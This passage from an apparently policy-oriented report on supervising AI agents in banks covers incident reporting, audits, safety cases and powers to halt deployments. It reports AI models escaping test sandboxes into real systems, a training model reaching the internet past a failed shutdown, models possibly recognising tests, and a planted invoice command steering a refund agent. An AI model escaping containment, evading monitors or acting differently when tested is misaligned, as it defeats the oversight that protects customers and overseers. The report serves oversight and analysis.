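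The bank might still argue that it has nothing to report. DORA covers events that compromise the security of a firm's systems, and an agent that pays false claims within its permissions hasn't broken into anything. But the definition of security includes the integrity of data and services, which the failure arguably damaged. A supervisor should settle this before an incident, because the four-hour reporting deadline is too short for a legal dispute. The deadline is also too short if the contract gives the integrator three days to hand over the logs.

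DORA also requires banks to check every month for repeated incidents with the same apparent cause, which together can count as a major incident. This rule suits agents because they are more likely to repeat a small mistake hundreds of times than to make one enormous mistake.

### Reporting near misses

Suppose a planted command in an invoice leads the refund agent to request a payment of 9,000 euros to a stranger's account, and the payment software rejects it. No money is lost, so no law in the table clearly requires a report. But ten other banks may use the same agent, and one of them may have a weaker payment limit.

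The OECD calls an event that caused harm an "AI incident" and one that could have caused harm an "AI hazard". The AI Act has no general duty to report hazards or minor incidents. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) argues for reporting events below the Act's threshold. DORA lets banks voluntarily report significant cyber threats, a category that would probably include the planted command but not a near miss caused by an innocent mistake.

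Aviation has used this kind of reporting for longer. Since 1976, pilots and other staff in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA rather than to the authority that can punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A financial supervisor could similarly promise not to fine a bank for a near miss it reports promptly, unless the bank acted deliberately or ignored earlier warnings.

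Reporting every near miss separately would overwhelm the supervisor. In the earlier example, the bank's reviewers stop about 2.8 wrong refunds a day, or 84 a month. The bank need only report a monthly total for each familiar type of error. It should report new types individually, along with any attempt by the agent to use a tool or account outside its permissions. The supervisor shouldn't rank banks by the number of reports, because the bank with the fewest may have the worst records.

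### Duplicate and missing reports

One failure can fall under several laws. If an attacker uses a flaw in the software firm's product to make the agent email customers' records to a stranger, the bank may have to report to its financial supervisor under DORA and to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The software firm may also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Three authorities could then open separate files on the same event, or count it as three incidents in their statistics.

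Under Article 73(9) of the AI Act, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law has to report only breaches of fundamental rights for the uses listed in Annex III. The Commission's draft applies this exemption to credit scoring and DORA, but is worded as if the AI system itself were the financial firm. The exemption in the Act depends on the provider's duties, so a bank that built its own credit-scoring agent could qualify, but a software firm that built one probably could not.

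A simpler remedy is for the firm that first discovers an incident to give it a reference number. Every firm then includes that number in its reports, along with a list of the other authorities it has told. The authorities can then match the reports without agreeing on a common form.

Missing reports are harder to deal with because nobody knows how many there are. Each firm may assume that another has reported, or the harm at any one customer may be too small to require a report. If the software firm's update causes 90,000 euros of wrong refunds at each of ten banks, every bank may conclude it is below DORA's cost threshold, although the total is 900,000 euros. Only the software firm can notice this, and the refund agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't require the firm to report. The banks' contracts should require the firm to tell all its customers and their supervisors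 about any fault that affects more than one customer.

Even a mandatory report may leave out basic facts. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. A supervisor can check for missing reports by comparing the reports it has received with customers' complaints, refunds that banks later reversed and refused requests in a sample of logs.

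## Auditing an agent and its provider

Firms write their own logs and incident reports, so a supervisor also needs someone outside the firm to check them. In an audit, a person who did not do the work examines it against stated criteria and reports the result. When a bank says it has had its refund agent audited, the supervisor should ask what the auditor examined, because "audit" can mean three different exercises.

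| Object of the audit | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm's management system | Whether the firm has procedures for assessing and correcting its agents, and follows them | How often the refund agent makes a mistake |
| The agent's behaviour | How often one version fails on a set of test cases | Whether the bank's settings and staff would catch a failure |
| The deployment, with its people and tools | Whether the agent, the payment software and the reviewers work together at this bank | How the agent performs at another bank, or after the next update |

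### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a firm to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. To certify a firm, an outside body reads its documents and interviews its staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

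If the software firm holds such a certificate, the bank has some evidence that a named person assesses each new version of the refund agent. The certificate doesn't show how many false claims the agent pays, because the firm could measure a high error rate, record it, decide to accept it and still keep the certificate. The certificate may also cover only one office or product, so the bank should read its statement of scope before relying on it.

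EthicAI, a British company that sells AI assurance, similarly argued in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not test whether human oversight of a particular model works. It recommended assessing each use of AI separately and tying every conclusion to evidence that a supervisor can see. EthicAI would profit if supervisors took this advice, but it is right about the standard, because a management standard is not meant to measure how one agent behaves.

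### When the AI Act requires an outside body

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 lets providers carry out the assessment themselves for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit scoring, employment and education. The provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design process, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. A CE mark on the bank's credit-scoring agent would therefore be based on the software firm's own assessment.

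Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers must use a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, in which case they can choose self-assessment. For regulated products such as medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment, which involves an outside body.

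The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so a financial supervisor that wants an outside audit of it has to require one under its own powers.

Self-assessment is cheap and fast, and the software firm knows its agent better than any outside auditor could. Its weakness is that the firm decides how thorough the assessment will be. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the wide discretion the Act gives providers and industry's influence over the technical standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

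### How much an auditor can see

An outsider without special access has to start from what developers publish, which is often very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A bank choosing among the 30 agents could not have compared their safety records from published results. These figures describe the end of 2025, and some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

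An auditor with access only to outputs can test a copy of the refund agent by submitting invented claims. This requires little cooperation and reveals many failures, but rarely their causes. For example, the auditor cannot tell whether the 200-euro limit is in the payment software or only in the model's instructions.

The auditor can answer that question from the logs and configuration, which show the permissions in force, the tool calls and the requests that the software refused. The auditor can also use them to check that the bank is running the version that the software firm tested.

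An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its weights and the calculations it performs on a given input, or retrain a copy, to look for abilities that the model does not display in ordinary tests. Usually only the model developer can grant this access, and the methods are still immature. Under the AI Act, a notified body can obtain a system's parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. An auditor with a limited budget would learn more about the refund agent from the payment software than from the model's internals.

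Auditors can learn things from staff and documents that no test can reveal, such as which faults engineers already know about and managers' reasons for accepting them. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted versions of its draft. METR could compare the two and see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

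An auditor can also test a firm's working controls by attacking them. In March 2026, METR reported on its *Updates* page that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read a description of the system would probably have missed them.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other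 case as serious.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR's reviews of these reports concern much larger dangers than a bank's refund errors, but they show in unusual detail what an outside reviewer can and cannot establish.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have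 detected a higher risk.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities holds only until a more capable model arrives. A supervisor who read only "METR agrees that risk is low" would miss this limit.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They found weak steps in the argument, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They could not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication check.

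For its next, more detailed assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

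The private material changed what METR could say about Anthropic's own account. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company accepted in the private version of the report that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

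Readers outside the company cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no redactions of information important to its conclusions except where noted.

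Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals. But they leave the public to rely on METR's judgment instead of the evidence. METR reduced this problem by listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not discuss. A supervisor can avoid it by obtaining the full version under a duty of confidentiality and requiring the published version to state which conclusions depend on removed material.

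### Whether METR was independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR itself disclosed some of his evidence, including that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published the autumn reviews, which count against any suspicion that METR would simply endorse whatever Anthropic wrote. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, and METR says that donations fund its work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

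Gyges has the stronger argument on authority, because Anthropic controlled what METR could examine, however honest METR was. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was due to check how Anthropic divided computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

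Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of employees. It also said the company expects evaluators not to own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and can change them. Evaluators would stop depending on Anthropic's terms only if they had a legal right of access that a supervisor could enforce.

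### Safety cases and how to attack them

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence, so an auditor can dispute a specific step instead of forming a general impression of the firm.

Suppose the bank claims that no single fault in its refund agent will expose the records of more than 100 customers. The agent handles about seven cases a minute, and a drill has shown that staff can stop it within ten minutes. The bank concludes that a fault could affect at most 70 customers.

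The auditor can first look for a missing step, which here is detecting the fault. The ten minutes start when somebody notices it, and the bank has offered no evidence of how long that takes. If noticing takes an hour, the agent will have handled about 490 cases before it stops. The auditor can also question the assumption that each case exposes only one person's records. If the transaction tool can return a list of 50 customers, three bad cases are enough to exceed the limit.

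The auditor should also check how the evidence was produced. The bank may have held its drill on a Tuesday morning with the manager in the room, so the auditor should repeat it unannounced at night. The auditor should also check whether separate safeguards can fail together. If the alarm relies on a log written by the agent's software, one fault in that software could both cause a leak and silence the alarm.

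METR challenged an earlier Risk Report in several of these ways in its May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

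METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An auditor should likewise give separate verdicts on whether the claim is probably true and whether the firm has shown that it is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The report bases this claim partly on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. An auditor should ask how many of the supporting claims would weaken at once if this were true.

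In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this kind of checking is yet the most useful work for outsiders. She took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to confirm or refute, so investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, which would also let other scientists judge the evaluators. Her objection is strong for a company's claims about catastrophic risk but weaker for a refund agent, because the bank can state its claims in euros, minutes and numbers of customers.

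### What a clean test result proves

Many safety cases include a statement such as "we ran 3,000 tests and found no failures". Suppose a failure means that the refund agent shows a customer someone else's transactions, and that p is its true probability in each case. The probability of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

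(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. At 10,000 decisions a day, that still allows up to ten such leaks a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

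The bank's routine of running 500 invented claims before each change is therefore good for catching gross faults but nearly useless for ruling out rare ones. A single leak in 3,000 tests also raises the upper bound considerably, to about 0.16%, or 16 leaks a day.

After repairing that fault, the firm cannot rerun the same 3,000 tests and report a clean result, because it has now adjusted the agent to those tests. It also cannot run five batches and report only the one without failures. The auditor should fix the number of tests in advance, see every result and keep some test cases secret from the software firm.

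The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the software firm wrote 100 basic claims and produced 30 versions of each by changing names and amounts, the agent may fail on all versions of a claim or on none. The sample is then closer to 100 tests than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 300 failures a day.

### When tests differ from live use

Even 300,000 independent tests provide little evidence about situations they leave out. Suppose 1% of real claims, or 100 a day, include a document written to manipulate the agent, and the test set contains none. The agent could fail on all of those claims and still pass every test.

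The test environment may also differ from the real one in ways nobody intended. In all four incidents Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in released versions, as is normal in such tests. An auditor cannot apply results from such a setting to a customer's system without checking each difference.

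Auditing is also difficult because a model may behave better when the input looks like a test. Invented customers with tidy names and round amounts could reveal that the input is a test. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the published measures.

An auditor can reduce these problems by drawing a random sample of real decisions from the logs. The 3/n rule then applies to the agent's actual work in that period, provided the reviewers can recognise a failure. At three minutes a case, reading 3,000 decisions takes 150 hours, or 25 six-hour working days. Software can do most of the checking for leaks of customer data by comparing the accounts the agent opened with the customer who was logged in.

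Real cases contain only attacks that criminals have already tried, so the auditor also needs specialists to invent new ones. To complete the audit of the deployment, the auditor tests the human reviewers with planted errors.

### Auditing again after an update

An audit of the agent's behaviour applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the model developer releases a new model every 90 days and a full audit takes 60 days, the bank has a current result only a third of the time.

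Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For the credit-scoring agent, the software firm would again carry out the assessment itself.

A workable approach for the refund agent is to match the extent of each audit to the change being made. The auditor could give the integrator automated tests to run before every update, and could then check the results remotely. A new underlying model or a new tool that can move money would require new tests and new attacks, but correcting a spelling mistake in a customer message would not. The software firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can remain valid through all these changes, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence about the current agent.

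The agent's use may change even when its software does not. EthicAI warns that certification can become outdated if nobody compares the certified scope with what the agent is doing. The bank can make this comparison without a consultant by checking the tasks in last month's log against those the auditor approved.

### Who pays the auditor

Commercial auditors have a more ordinary conflict of interest than METR's. The firm they audit usually chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. An auditor that also sells advice may assess controls that its own colleagues designed.

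The AI Act forbids notified bodies to take part in designing, selling or using the systems they assess, and requires them to be independent of the provider. No such rule covers an auditor that a bank hires voluntarily for its refund agent. A financial supervisor could fill the gap by selecting the auditor from an approved list and having the bank pay a fixed fee. It could also bar the auditor from selling other services to any of the four firms for two years, and require the auditor to send the full findings to the supervisor and the bank at the same time.

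Strict independence rules would shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many of them have worked for the companies they would examine. The pool is already small, since few people know both agents and banking. EthicAI reports from its own assessments that only a small group can choose the right tests for a particular use and judge whether the evidence is sufficient, although an assurance firm has an obvious reason to call its expertise scarce.

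### Supervisors' shortage of expertise

Supervisors recruit from the same pool of specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks of specialist work on one question at one company. According to the METR page, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a sum that few supervisors could match for a single team.

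Banks that use the same agent could reduce audit work by sharing the test of the agent itself. If testing the refund agent takes six person-weeks and checking one bank's settings and staff takes one more, separate audits for ten banks would take 70 person-weeks. One shared test and ten local checks would take 16. The shared test has to cover the version and tools that all ten banks use, and any bank with an extra tool must pay for its own additional tests.

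The supervisor still needs enough staff of its own to judge the auditors. It could repeat part of one audit in ten, using the original test cases and some new ones, and compare the results. If an auditor found no failures in 3,000 tests and the supervisor's staff find five in 500, either the agent has changed or the original tests were too easy.

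## Limiting, suspending and restarting deployment

Suppose that in those five failures out of 500 tests, the refund agent showed a customer someone else's transactions. At that rate, it could be leaking records about 100 times a day. The supervisor has to decide whether to let the agent keep running while the bank looks for the cause.

### Refusing, narrowing or stopping

A supervisor can refuse to let a deployment begin, narrow what a running agent may do, or stop it. Refusing usually does the least harm, because no customer depends on the agent yet. Stopping the agent can do a lot of harm, because honest customers have to wait for their money. Narrowing keeps the service going with less at risk. For example, the bank might lower the cap per refund, withdraw one tool, or go back to having staff pay the refunds that the agent proposes.

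Financial supervisors cannot easily refuse an agent before it is deployed, because a bank generally needs no separate licence to deploy one, and under the AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring agent assesses its own product. Unless a supervisor requires banks to notify it beforehand, it will learn of many agents only after launch.

The table gives workable conditions for each decision. The figures are illustrative.

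| Finding | Agent not yet in use | Agent already running |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested whether reviewers catch errors | Refuse until the bank has run a planted-error test | Staff handle refunds above €1,000 themselves until the bank has run one |
| Logs are missing | Refuse | Withdraw any tool that leaves no record; stop payments if the ledger and the log still disagree after a day |
| No firm holds a necessary duty | Refuse until a firm accepts it | Freeze updates and new tools; narrow the agent after ten working days |
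| Errors exceed the agreed limit | Keep the agent in testing | Return to the previous stage of release; stop above a second, higher limit |
| A serious incident has no known cause | Refuse | Stop the function involved |
| The bank gave the supervisor false information | Refuse until an outsider has checked the bank's other statements | Stop whatever the supervisor allowed because of the false statement |

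Missing logs call for a strict response because, without them, nobody can tell whether anything else is wrong. An unassigned duty is usually less urgent because the agent may still be working well. If nobody is assigned to test updates, for example, the danger comes with the next update.

An error limit has to be calculated, or it will trigger too often or too rarely. Suppose the bank checks a random 96 of the 9,600 small decisions each day and the agent normally gets 1% wrong. If the bank restricts the agent whenever a day's sample contains five or more errors, chance alone will trigger the limit about once a year. If a bad update pushes the error rate to 10%, the sample has a 97% chance of reaching the limit on the first day. But if the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is about 4% each day. The bank therefore needs a second limit on the weekly or monthly total to catch slow deterioration.

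Software should apply some of these limits automatically, as it does with the refund agent's daily total. A person has to judge whether an incident is unexplained or a statement was false, which takes longer.

### Who can restrict an agent

The AI Act requires the firms to act first. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. Under Article 26(5), the bank must suspend its credit-scoring agent as soon as it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even if there is no breach of the Act. Firms lose money by carrying out either duty, so a supervisor needs powers of its own.

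Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents such a risk. For a bank's credit-scoring agent, this authority will normally be the financial supervisor. If the agent breaks the Act, the authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the firm doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system nationally. Article 82 also lets the authority act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

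The refund agent makes 210,000 decisions in three weeks, so fifteen working days is a long deadline for an agent. The authority can set a shorter one, and usually should for agents.

Article 79 is not limited to high-risk systems. It could apply to a refund agent that leaks customers' records, because privacy is a fundamental right, but probably not to one that overpays by 160,000 euros, because the only loss is the bank's money.

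Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Restricting a model affects every agent built on it, including those that work properly. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

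Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these arrangements are fast enough. They argue that occasional monitoring doesn't equip regulators to intervene in what agents do, and that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention.

Financial supervisors have broader powers over the firms they authorise. Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to take or refrain from specific actions, and can vary or cancel the firm's permission to do business. It could, for example, forbid a bank from letting an agent pay refunds without a person's approval. The Authority can act if the firm is likely to fall short of the basic conditions for authorisation, or to advance an objective such as protecting consumers. The requirement can take effect immediately if the Authority reasonably considers this necessary,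 and the firm can then challenge it before a tribunal. Firms often agree to such requirements voluntarily.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, has a similar power. In the European Union, banking supervisors can restrict a bank's operations or make it reduce the risk in its products and systems, including outsourced ones. These powers suit the refund agent because they don't depend on whether it is high-risk. They don't apply directly to the software firm, but barring every bank from using the agent would have much the same effect as withdrawing it.

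### How much the supervisor should have to prove

A bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026 would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Power | What the authority must show | Who decides first |
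|---|---|---|
| UK financial requirement | The firm is likely to fall short of basic conditions, or acting advances an objective | The supervisor; a tribunal can review it |
| AI Act, Article 79 | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | The market surveillance authority |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | A catastrophic risk is imminent | A court |

The bill deals with blocking a whole model, which could interrupt thousands of businesses at once, so a higher standard is reasonable than for one bank's agent. A court hearing also protects developers from officials who want to punish them for political reasons.

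The word "imminent" is harder to defend. After an unexplained failure, nobody can predict what the model will do next, so the government would struggle to show that a danger was imminent, especially when it knew little about that danger. Companies don't hold themselves to this standard. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026 because a control had failed, without any sign that a catastrophe was close. A better rule would allow a short, narrow restriction when there is evidence that an important safeguard has failed, and require stronger proof for each extension. A court could still review the first restriction within days.

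### What Knight Capital did without a stop control

On the morning of 1 August 2012, fast trading software cost Knight Capital, a large American broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function no longer in use. When trading began, the eighth server started running that function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order was complete. The system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

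Before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not designed them as alerts. Knight also had no written procedure for such an emergency, and when trading went wrong, its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse because those servers began to run the old function too.

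The Commission's market access rule, in force since 2011, already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond set limits. Knight had some, but they did not stop the orders from going out, and it paid a $12 million penalty. European rules for algorithmic trading now require a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue, and must know which algorithm and trader each order came from.

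The refund agent's actions need to be identifiable in the same way. Knight's repair attempt also shows the risk of a popular safeguard, restoring an earlier version. If a bank restores yesterday's version while the agent is still paying customers, and both versions share the faulty setting, the bank loses time and may add a second problem. It should halt payments before looking for the cause.

A trading stop control cancels orders that have not yet gone through but doesn't undo completed trades. Knight was left holding billions of dollars of shares it had never wanted. Similarly, a stop control for refunds doesn't reverse refunds that have already been paid.

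### Cruise and the missing part of the story

California's suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, is a useful precedent because the state quickly restricted Cruise's operations and cited the company's disclosures as one reason.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

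The Department said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said the video Cruise showed officials on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped. The Department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. Staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators. In November 2024, in a separate federal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation of the crash.

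A supervisor should not have to prove intent to deceive before it restricts an agent. If a bank reports a wrong payment but omits that the agent then emailed the customer's records to a stranger, the supervisor will misjudge the danger whatever the bank's motive. Intent matters more when setting the penalty. To avoid a dispute like the one over the video, the supervisor can ask for the complete log and a signed account, and compare the two.

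Cruise's suspension had no fixed end, but the Department told the company the steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement. Without such conditions, a firm can't know what to fix, and a supervisor under pressure may lift the restriction only because time has passed.

### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the attack involved compromised accounts at four services. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

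METR (2026) investigated on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. OpenAI also chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. That period included some activity before the test runs began on 7 July, and METR doesn't suggest that the choice of dates hid anything. Still, a supervisor that orders an investigation should choose the period itself.

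On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It also introduced a time limit for responding to alarms (Fortune, 2026). Automated monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test immediately. This is a good rule for any agent because it requires staff to pause when they are unsure, without waiting for proof that something is wrong.

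Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require a pause. Its models had broken into real systems during tests, though the tested versions lacked the cyber safeguards of the released ones. A supervisor should test any developer's claim that it won't need to stop, and require a stop control whatever the result.

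OpenAI's new rule failed about a month later. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. TechSpot reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

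OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet. Monitoring detected this quickly, as OpenAI had assumed, but did not stop it.

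OpenAI's two conditions for resuming were that it confirm it had closed the gap and that it do more adversarial testing. Neither condition expressly mentioned the failed shutdown. OpenAI would not resume training the affected model, and planned a new run with further alignment improvements. On 28 September, while the pause continued, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper described full safety cases as a goal OpenAI was still working towards.

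Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. By then, the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart.

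OpenAI deserves credit for pausing without being ordered to and for publishing an embarrassing failure. But it also set the conditions, judged whether it had met them and chose when to tell the public. OpenAI has since called for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

### What a 35-second halt does and does not solve

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research uses of its models and can stop any of them. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

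凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking them up each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while the company's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

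Refusing requests by default is the most useful part of the design for a supervisor to copy. Otherwise, an attacker or a fault that disables the stop control lets the agent continue. But refusing by default also means that a breakdown in the stop control interrupts a healthy service, so the control has to be very reliable.

At 10,000 decisions a day, the refund agent would make about four more decisions if halting it took 35 seconds. But the halt comes only after an alert and an investigation. The next table assumes that the alert comes after 15 minutes, as in September, and that staff then take the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rule gave them to investigate.

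| Step | Time | Decisions in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring raises the alarm | 15 minutes | 104 |
| Staff investigate | 30 minutes | 208 |
| The halt takes effect | 35 seconds | 4 |

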